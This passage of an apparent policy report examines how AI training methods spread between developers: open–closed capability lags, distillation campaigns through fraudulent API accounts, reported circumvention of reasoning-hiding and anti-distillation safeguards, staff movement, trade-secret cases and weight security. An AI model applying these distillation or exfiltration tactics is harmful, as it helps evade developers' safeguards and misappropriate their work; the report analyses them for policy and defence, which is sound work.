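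The largest transformer tested had only 29 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation. If it holds, a leaked method of this kind would help a wealthy competitor far more than a group of volunteers, and no single rate of progress would apply to every developer.

Some of the slower estimates agree with each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply halving times between six and eight months, though one of them is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

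### What goes into a lag

Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one on a test four months later. The developer may have stolen the closed model's training recipe, read it in a paper, or worked it out alone. The developer may also have bought cheaper chips, or trained the model on the closed model's outputs or on questions like those in the test. The lag alone doesn't show which of these happened, since any of them could produce it. Better security would have lengthened the lag if the developer stole the recipe, but not if the developer worked it out alone.

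The follower may also have reached the same score without the leader's method. If a laboratory invents a cheaper way to train, a rival could erase its lead in test scores within months by spending more on computing, and the laboratory could still be the only one that knows the method.

The published figures probably understate how far behind followers are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. It also notes that leading laboratories do not always release their best models. If a laboratory uses a model internally for five months before releasing it, and a follower matches it four months after the release, the published lag is four months but the real lag is nine, unless the follower also held its model back. The longer figure is the relevant one for restricted sharing, because a laboratory's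 head start begins when it has the method.

A follower's model can be cheaper to use than a leading one. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5. V4-Pro would have cost $0.28 a task at DeepSeek's advertised prices. A user who needs only last year's capability may prefer the follower's model, however far it trails.

### Did secrecy lengthen the lag?

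Leading laboratories published less about their methods over these years, which could have slowed their rivals and lengthened the lag. Epoch's average lag did rise from three months to four, but the average gap in scores rose only from about 7 points to 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 for the newer figure. The older average covers nearly three years and the newer one only five months, so one strong release could have changed the newer average noticeably.

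Other measurements show the gap narrowing. AISI's internal tests put open-weight models released between January and September 2025 six to ten months behind on cybersecurity, while the models it tested in 2026 were four to seven months behind. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming problems. DeepSeek-R1 followed the preview version of o1 after only four months, though it did not close the gap completely.

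Even a clear trend in the lag would not show whether secrecy slows followers. Secrecy might have slowed them while distillation and extra computing sped them up by the same amount, leaving the lag unchanged. Or the lag might have grown only because the leaders' computing budgets grew faster than the followers'.

To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers would need to know when a laboratory first used each method, whether and when the laboratory published it, and when each rival began using it or an equivalent. They could then compare how fast published and withheld methods of similar difficulty had spread. Most of those dates are in the internal records of competing companies.

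## Copying a model through its outputs

Nobody has to steal a file or hire an engineer to learn from a rival's model. Distillation needs only the model's answers, and much of it is harmless. Developers routinely distil their own large models, known as teachers, into smaller students that cost less to run. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gave Google's Gemini Flash models as an example. (Helen Toner leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.)

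### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at programming. Its engineers collect 100,000 programming problems, send them to a stronger model through its API and save the answers. They run the code and throw out whatever fails. Then they train their own model to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. For each token, the training program calculates

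loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. If p is 0.2, the loss is 1.6. The program adjusts the student's parameters to lower the loss, and if p rises to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.2. After millions of these adjustments, the student's answers look much more like the teacher's.

In the method that Google researchers introduced in 2015, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which gave it more information than the text alone. If the teacher gives "Canberra" a 90% chance of coming next and "Sydney" 8%, the student learns both numbers, whereas a student that sees only the text learns just that the answer was Canberra. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, pointed out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access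 through an API don't reveal the information needed for the original method, so a rival has to use the text.

Small distillation experiments need little equipment. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can detect distillation, used two Nvidia H200 chips to train each student model, with three passes through the teacher's answers.

A teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, write new problems for it to practise on, or clean up its training data.

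### What the student doesn't get

A student model picks up its teacher's habits as well as its skills. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, attributes to training on Claude's answers. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) argues that if a teacher can reproduce training examples its developer collected privately, anyone who trains on its outputs may get them too.

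Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, mostly by supplying data, but nobody can take a whole model this way, as Toner stressed. The developer still needs a base model, chips, and the software and staff to run them.

A model's outputs don't contain its training recipe. If a laboratory's engineers cut the cost of a training run by a third by dividing the work better among their chips, a rival could put a billion questions to the finished model without learning how they did it. If the engineers instead found a way to make the model better at long programming tasks, the rival still wouldn't learn the method, but it could give its own model some of the skill by training it on the first model's work on such tasks. Keeping methods secret therefore protects cost savings better than new abilities.

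A laboratory exposes its model to copying when it starts selling access. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of outputs to train competing models, but they cannot see what happens to the text after they deliver it. Even an honest customer's exchanges may reach a competitor. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that some resellers record their users' exchanges with Claude and sell the records to other developers. The company also reported that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it did not offer to the general public.

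### The accusations

OpenAI began complaining about distillation in early 2025. On 12 February 2026 it wrote to the House select committee on competition with China, alleging that DeepSeek was still trying to distil leading American models. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced most of the hostile activity it saw to China and a little to Russia. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI also warned that copied models often lose the original's safeguards, which makes misuse in fields such as biology easier.

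Anthropic published numbers eleven days later. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its September report described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers:

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
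|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
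| SenseTime | Not accused | No total given |

These counts are a poor measure of how much training data each company obtained. Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their models' work. The companies saved at least some of those exchanges for training, but others may have been used only to answer customers.

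In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

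VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot credited its Kimi K3 model's gains to architectural changes and denied that they came from distillation, in comments to Chinese media. When American officials raised distillation in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. The Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment, a US official told Reuters in a report carried by Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

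A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) countered that Washington wanted to keep access to advanced AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests. Fortune (2026) brought up Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

### How far to believe them

Chinese developers almost certainly train on the outputs of American models, and Toner called the evidence strong. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found researchers openly describing the practice. One team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model.

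Published papers don't confirm the secret campaigns, though, so the public mostly has Anthropic's word for them. Anthropic said it identified the companies through internet addresses and details attached to their requests. In Moonshot's case, it said, those details matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also said other companies had sometimes seen the same activity. These are sensible grounds, but outsiders can't check the records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the February post to argue for the chip export controls it already supported.

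The agencies listed a dozen American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled to train R1 and V3. The list includes Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out in July and August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 that January. The agencies may have been counting later versions of V3, or every model that DeepSeek had queried. The list also omits o1, so it is weak evidence about how DeepSeek caught up with that model. DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are on the list and were already available.

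The most specific claim that the NSA, CISA and FBI made about Moonshot is also in doubt. They wrote that the company had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to affect K3. Only one of the cases Anthropic described in September involved a Fable or Mythos model, and that appears to be an attempt by Z.ai. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic did not publish. But their list of Moonshot's sources also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so they evidently counted permitted uses as well as forbidden ones.

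### What students gain in experiments

In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on solutions from three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on the harder MATH:

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
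| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Access to the teacher's reasoning helped enormously on the easy problems but added only one to five percentage points on the hard ones. The untrained model scored below 1% on school arithmetic, which suggests that it often failed to set out an answer at all. Some of the gain probably came from learning to do that, and a company whose model already works would gain less.

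Larger students can score close to their teacher. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, the one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. DeepSeek could train the students on all of R1's reasoning because it had developed R1, so a rival training on outputs from somebody else's API should expect to do worse.

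The best model is not always the best teacher. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), student models learned more from their own reasoning than from that of R1, a stronger model. The paper attributes this to differences in notation and level of detail, which force the student to change its style while also learning to solve harder problems. Lambert reported a similar difficulty in open projects, where the best teacher often turns out to be a smaller, unexpected model.

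### How much of the catching up it explains

Epoch AI has independently made a rough estimate that distillation may let a developer match a broad set of abilities with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. The gap in computing between some Chinese companies and the American leaders was about tenfold. The evidence for the estimate is patchy and includes Olmo 3, which beat other open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the reason, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on its effect.

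If the true saving is threefold, it would equal a year of ordinary algorithmic progress at the slowest rate in the previous section. At the fastest rate, which already reflects some distillation, it would equal a little over three months.

Lambert estimated in February that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. One stage of Olmo 3's training used 20 billion, and Epoch AI estimated that distilling R1 would take around 4 billion. That left the two companies with plenty of material, though much of it may have been useless. Lambert thought the data could improve their models meaningfully but did not consider it crucial. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but Anthropic later counted eighty times as many from DeepSeek in two weeks, so that judgement may need revising.

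His main reason for doubt was that in reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's attempts can't replace them. The developer must still pay for the computing to generate them. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, which also uses distillation, agreed in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that copied data mostly gets a model started, while the big improvements come from reinforcement learning. He suspected that Chinese developers distil because it costs much less than paying human experts, though China has plenty of them. If he is right, cutting off the outputs would raise these developers' costs more than it would limit what they can eventually build.

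One American official told Reuters that Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Toner also thought distillation was unlikely to be the main factor.

A delay at Z.ai gives the officials some support. The company planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that an unnamed person told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. If so, losing access to the outputs of American models helped delay a major release. But this is a single anonymous source, and flagship models run late for many reasons.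 Z.ai still released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, that month.

The evidence suggests that distillation helps companies that can already train good models follow the leaders more cheaply and quickly, but it doesn't support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of what those companies do.

### Defences and what they cost

Developers can hide a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, or show users only a summary, as Anthropic now does with Claude. This helps, but *The Distillation Game* found that student models still learned a fair amount from summaries. Rivals have also found ways to make models reveal the reasoning they were supposed to hide, though they may not always need it. In *TraceForge* (2026), researchers had another model write new reasoning to go with Fable 5's answers. A student trained on the result did better at nearly every stage than one trained on Fable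 5's own reasoning. This result needs independent confirmation because the student was small and the paper also advertises a data service.

When a company hides its model's reasoning, honest developers also lose a way to see why the model went wrong, and researchers lose material to study. Lambert recalled that some prominent early research on reasoning had built on the text that Google's Gemini once displayed.

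Companies also look for suspicious accounts. Anthropic watches for large numbers of similar requests from coordinated accounts, and may ask users to prove their identity. Toner warned that many such measures will probably flag legitimate users too. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers would flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers.

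These errors matter more when the customer doesn't know about them. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. A wrongly suspected hospital or software firm would then pay for worse answers without warning.

A defence at one company can also send distillers to another. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Fable 5's cybersecurity skills but gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results. It then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model because its staff thought those were less well protected. Companies therefore have good reason to share what they know, and Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to cooperate. A laboratory that relies on restricted sharing also can't keep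 a skill from distillers if they can copy it from a less protected public model.

### Threats of sanctions

Distillation itself was still legal in late 2026. Using a company's model to build a competitor may breach its terms of service, which is a contract matter, and using stolen cards or credentials to get access is fraud. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it inaccurate to call the copying "theft". A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that neither Chinese nor American law defines distillation clearly, and that American companies had therefore chosen to lobby rather than sue.

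The lobbying had some success. On 5 June the White House told government agencies to work with companies against malicious distillation. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that Americans cannot sell to without a licence. The next day Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers to address unlawful copying with narrow rules and leave ordinary distillation alone.

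According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the US government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the list over distillation by mid-October. Sources told Reuters that a government committee had approved listing DeepSeek as a security risk in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid angering Beijing (The Straits Times, *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, 2026).

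The restriction introduced on 19 November targets chips. It requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, and some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation would probably affect Chinese developers' smaller updates first, while losing rented computing power would do more to delay their flagship models.

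## Staff who move, theft and accidental disclosure

Engineers who find a cheaper way to divide a training run among ten thousand chips can explain it to a new employer in an afternoon. A rival that learns nothing about the method from the finished model may still get it by hiring one of those engineers or stealing the files that describe it. Economists have studied hiring for decades, but public knowledge of theft and accidental disclosure comes mostly from courts and newspapers.

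### What a firm learns from a recruit

Patents let economists trace ideas, because each patent cites earlier inventions that it builds on. In a 2011 study, Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal matched patents that inventors had filed before changing firms with similar patents by other people. They then compared how often the hiring firm cited each group before and after the move. The firm's use of its recruit's earlier inventions slightly more than tripled (a rise of about 219%). But almost half of the increase came from the recruit's own later work, and the recruit's role did not diminish quickly. The new colleagues learned something, but much of the knowledge stayed with the recruit.

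Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu reported in 2003 that engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones were more likely to transfer knowledge when their expertise was far from what the new employer already knew. If that holds in AI, a company that has never trained a large model may learn more from hiring an OpenAI engineer than Google would.

These studies are limited as evidence about secrets because a patent publishes the invention, so the hiring firm could have read about the recruit's earlier work without hiring anyone. A former employee may be the only source of an unpublished method, so a recruit could matter more than the patent studies suggest.

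An employer can try to delay such transfers with a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce these agreements since 1872, with narrow exceptions, and since 2024 its law has voided them no matter where the employee signed them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California.

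The best-known test of how enforcing non-competes affects mobility comes from Michigan. In 1985 its legislature repealed a ban on the agreements, apparently by accident, while reforming competition law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming compared Michigan's inventors with inventors in states that still didn't enforce non-competes, and found that mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states. The fall was sharper among people with narrow technical specialities, who would include many AI researchers.

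A 2006 study by Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found that men with degrees who worked in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40% more often than the sample average. California's refusal to enforce non-competes can't be the whole explanation, because Californians in other industries were covered by the same law and did not move unusually often. These results suggest that enforceable non-competes would slow the movement of staff between laboratories but not come close to stopping it.

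Even a short delay before staff join a competitor could be valuable, because AI methods go out of date quickly. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some of its British staff to noncompete agreements lasting up to a year. At the rates of progress discussed earlier, a method that cuts the cost of training by a third is equivalent to between 1 and 4.5 months of ordinary improvement. After a year's wait, an engineer's knowledge of such methods would often be out of date.

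### Counting AI workers as they move

Recent studies follow AI workers in particular. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to test whether 3,502 American public companies benefited from the firms they hired from. For each company, they averaged the share of staff working on AI at the firms its AI recruits came from, weighted by the number of recruits from each. If a company hired three AI workers from a firm where 1% of the staff worked on AI, and one from a firm where 5% did, its average would be 2%.

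Companies with higher figures had higher sales for a given amount of labour, capital and materials. The effect was small, at around 0.5% by Wang and colleagues' estimate, compared with 2–3% in older studies of information technology staff. The 0.5% appears to be the coefficient in their logarithmic equation, in which case hiring from firms with twice the AI share is associated with about 0.35% more sales. Wang and colleagues argue that the effect is large relative to the number of workers involved, because AI workers made up only 0.2% of the workforce, compared with about 2% for technology staff.

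The paper mainly claims that the benefit comes from hiring out of flat organisations, which have few layers of management. But it measures flatness by dividing a firm's total staff by its number of layers, and it allows at most twelve layers. A company with 120,000 employees and twelve layers scores 10,000, while one with 1,000 employees and four layers scores 250. The measure may therefore mostly pick out large firms. The benefit may also arise because better-run companies attract recruits from AI-heavy firms. The researchers tried to account for this by using, among other things, differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements. The direction of the effect stayed the same, but they placed little weight on the size of those estimates.

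Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, mapped moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The 10% of firms that attracted the most AI workers took 56% of them in 2010 and 73% in 2022. But the firms at the centre of the network kept changing. In the United States, about 73% of the central firms in one year were still central the next, compared with 91% for other kinds of work. A laboratory therefore can't rely on the previous year's moves to predict which rivals its engineers will join.

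A rise of one standard deviation in a firm's position in this network was also associated with about 2.3% higher enterprise value the following year, even after controlling for the number of AI staff. Investors may be paying for knowledge that the recruits brought, or they may just be impressed by the hiring.

Wang and colleagues infer from rising sales that knowledge moved, and Li and colleagues measure staff movement and market value. Neither group observed a method passing from one company to another. Most of the firms in their data were using AI in ordinary business, not building leading models.

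### From Google Brain to OpenAI to Anthropic

Staff moves closely connect the frontier laboratories. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) traced the careers of about 60 prominent people through some 40 organisations. They found that OpenAI was at the centre and that its early talent came mainly from Google Brain, Google's former AI research group.

Dario Amodei joined Google Brain in October 2015 and moved to OpenAI in July 2016, where he became vice president of research. Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, also moved from Google Brain to OpenAI. Both left between December 2020 and February 2021 over disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. These included Tom Brown, lead author of the GPT-3 paper; Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked on the scaling laws; and Jack Clark, who as OpenAI's policy director had welcomed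 MIRI's experiment with not publishing its research.

OpenAI had already published the scaling laws and a good deal about GPT-3, so the former staff who founded Anthropic did not need to take any documents to build something similar. They also knew which experiments had failed and how the training runs had gone, which OpenAI had not published. In December 2021, within a year of its founding, Anthropic described language models with up to 52 billion parameters. EleutherAI, working from public papers, finished its 20-billion-parameter model the following month. Unpublished knowledge may have helped Anthropic, but Anthropic had also raised $124 million while EleutherAI depended on donated chips, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from knowledge.

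This case is awkward for restricted sharing because everyone involved professed concern about AI risk. OpenAI could not have kept its methods from Anthropic by leaving it off a list of trusted partners, since Anthropic's founders had helped develop them. Fletcher and Khan argue that Anthropic then added to the competitive pressure that its founders had partly hoped to moderate.

People also move back. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had led the later stages of GPT-4o's training, and Sam Schoenholz, who had led the model's optimisation, left OpenAI for the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. All three returned in January 2026, after about 15 months. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and to Thinking Machines in February 2025. Fletcher and Khan reasonably treat such moves as transfers of knowledge, but their evidence consists of job histories, and they don't identify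 a particular secret that an employee took to another laboratory.

They estimate that the founders spent roughly two to four years at OpenAI before leaving. If all staff typically stayed four years, about 2% would leave each month. If a quarter of those who left took a method to a rival, departures alone would produce the leak rate of 0.5% per person per month assumed in the earlier calculation of head starts.

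### What the law lets an employee keep

American federal law protects information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily work it out. But a rival may discover the same thing independently, or learn it by taking apart a product it has bought. Employees may also use their general skills at a new job. An engineer who learned to diagnose failing training runs at one laboratory may do so at the next, but may not take the first laboratory's code.

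What a researcher remembers about how a model was made falls between skill and code. Many courts protect a trade secret even if the employee has only memorised it. But the 2016 federal trade secrets statute forbids judges to keep someone out of a job merely because of what that person knows, and California's courts have rejected the argument that an employee who takes a similar job will inevitably reveal secrets. A laboratory usually has to show that its former employee took or used something specific.

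A secret that fits in one sentence is very hard to protect when staff move. Suppose a DeepMind researcher had joined a competitor early in 2022, before DeepMind published its formula for balancing model size against the amount of training text, and had suggested training a smaller model on more text. The competitor could have confirmed the idea with a few cheap experiments. Its records would then have shown its own staff discovering the result, and DeepMind would have had no missing file to offer as evidence. Knowledge of failed approaches is even harder to protect, because a researcher can steer new colleagues away from them without leaving a trace in the finished model.

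xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran into the problem of proof when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had recruited its staff to get confidential information about its Grok models, and that two of them had admitted taking secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and allowed xAI to try again. According to Dagens' *Court throws out Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI*, she noted that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but had alleged nothing about the conduct of OpenAI itself.

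On 15 June Lin also dismissed the amended complaint, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* explains that the dismissal was with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the claim again. Lin ruled on the adequacy of the complaint, not on whether the recruits had taken anything, and she left open xAI's separate suit against Xuechen Li, one of the engineers. Nobody has shown that anything from xAI improved OpenAI's models.

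### Two thousand pages from Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is much better documented because he copied files. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023 he uploaded them to his personal cloud account, and in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. Prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages. San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that these pages described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips into one supercomputer. That software is close to this report's running example, the method for dividing a training run.

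While still at Google, Ding joined investor meetings for a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and then founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document in which the company mentioned experience with Google's "ten-thousand-card computational power platform" and said it just needed to replicate and upgrade the platform. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identification card at Google to make Ding appear to be at work when he was in China promoting his company.

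A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison, NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) puts the number of sanctioned Chinese entities at five.

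As far as is publicly known, neither Rongshu nor Zhisuan gained any capability from the files. Chhabria called the theft systematic and brazen at sentencing, but Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling. Both descriptions may be fair, because Ding went on copying for about a year, but a start-up would have needed a great deal of money, scarce chips and experienced staff to turn the documents into a working supercomputer. Much of the material also concerned chips that Google had designed for its own data centres, so a company using other hardware would have had to adapt it.

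A well-funded competitor could have acquired similar knowledge lawfully. Wang and colleagues note that Meta reportedly offered some leading AI researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million in 2025. Even a recruit who brings no files can answer questions about what works, and a new employer usually learns more from those answers than from a stolen manual.

### An intruder, a torrent and a packaging mistake

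In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the design of the company's technology. The New York Times reported this in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the FBI. They decided against announcing the breach because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

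Nobody outside OpenAI knows which discussions the hacker read, or whether he passed them on. There is no known capability gain from the breach. But engineers often explain a method more clearly to each other in a chat than in a paper, including why they chose it and what went wrong the first time. Learning that an expensive experiment failed could help a rival more than many pages of working code.

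The weights of Meta's LLaMA models leaked the same winter. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect.

This leak clearly gave many people access to a model they could never have trained. Within days a programmer had released software that ran the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop, and hobbyists began to modify them. But the leak probably did very little to advance the frontier. Meta had already published a paper describing LLaMA's design and training data, so the leak revealed little about method, and the leading laboratories had better models of their own. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks after the link appeared.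 The lost secrecy also mattered little to Meta in the end, since the company let the public download a successor, Llama 2, that July.

Anthropic accidentally disclosed internal material twice in March 2026. Fortune reported late that month that the company had left thousands of unpublished files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. Competitors learned that Anthropic had a model it considered a large advance, less than two weeks before they would have learned it anyway. A few days later, Anthropic released an update of Claude Code, its programming tool, with a file that let outsiders reconstruct the tool's source code of about half a million lines. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release.

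The code contained the instructions and software that let Claude work on long programming tasks, including those for managing what the model can see, but not Claude's weights or the recipe for training it. Copies spread too fast for Anthropic to recall them. Developers of rival tools could study how a successful product handled problems they also faced, and some programmers soon rewrote the code in other languages. It is unknown how much any competitor's product improved as a result.

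### Leaks that nobody records

Ding made his first upload on 21 May 2022, while Cottier was researching how models like GPT-3 spread. Cottier left theft out of his study because he knew of no case. The public did not hear of Ding until his indictment in March 2024. The intrusion at OpenAI stayed out of the news for more than a year, and might never have become public if nobody had talked to a reporter.

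The known cases are therefore poor evidence of how often methods leak. They also overrepresent leaks that are easy to detect, such as public download links and thefts by careless people. A state intelligence service that copied a laboratory's notes would have every reason to use them secretly. In the most ordinary kind of leak, a new employee answers a colleague's question from memory, and neither may think of it as a leak. Copied files are overrepresented because copying a file can leave a log.

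It may exaggerate the damage from any one leak, though. Prosecutors and companies that sue have reasons to describe the stolen material as extremely valuable, and a document may be useless to the person who took it.

### Guarding a file and guarding an idea

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published the standard study of how to protect model weights. Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways an attacker might steal them, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in software. They also defined five levels of security, ranging from one that would stop amateurs to one that would withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Their advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights, storing them centrally and cutting the number of people with access.

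All of that is suited to protecting large files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If a laboratory limits the data leaving its secure systems to 10 megabits a second, a thief needs more than 18 days to copy the model out, or over four if he first compresses it to a quarter of its size. Ten pages of notes on how the laboratory trained the model would take about a fortieth of a second over the same connection, and the thief could also read the notes and remember what they said, without transferring any file.

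More people need to know a laboratory's training recipe than need to be able to copy its model weights. Most employees can use a model, test it and build products on it through an API without being able to copy the weights, but nobody can improve a training recipe without knowing what it is. A laboratory could divide the recipe among teams so that few people know all of it. General Groves divided work on the atomic bomb in this way, but Klaus Fuchs still passed information about its design to the Soviet Union.

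Barnett and Scher, who wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), work at MIRI, which by then had turned from technical research to policy. They thought that AI projects were far from able to keep model weights from a determined state, and that security for methods, which they call algorithmic secrets, was probably even more neglected. They offer no measurements to support this judgement. They mostly raise questions about these secrets, such as what laboratories could learn from the Manhattan Project, whether a government could use the laws that let it classify nuclear information from the moment someone thinks of it, and what anyone could do to limit the spread of a secret that is already out.

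Methods are easier to guard when they are too complex to remember. Google's system for coordinating its chips filled thousands of pages, and few engineers could rebuild it from memory. Anyone taking a method like that has to copy files, so a laboratory can watch for unusual downloads and later use them as evidence in court. DeepMind's finding about training smaller models on more text was simple enough that an employee could have remembered it and taken it elsewhere without copying anything.

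## How a demonstrated advance speeds up chip makers

A laboratory's success might help its rivals even if the laboratory loses no files, engineers or outputs, because most of those rivals depend on the same few chip suppliers. Hobbhahn and Räuker raised this concern about Nvidia. Another company's chip might prove that a design works. A type of AI model might succeed so clearly that it becomes worth building chips to suit it. Or a popular product might bring in so many orders that chip makers expand their factories. A chip maker has to understand a rival's chip or a new model before it can design a response, but it needs no such understanding to see that orders have risen.

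### Google's TPU and Nvidia's tensor cores

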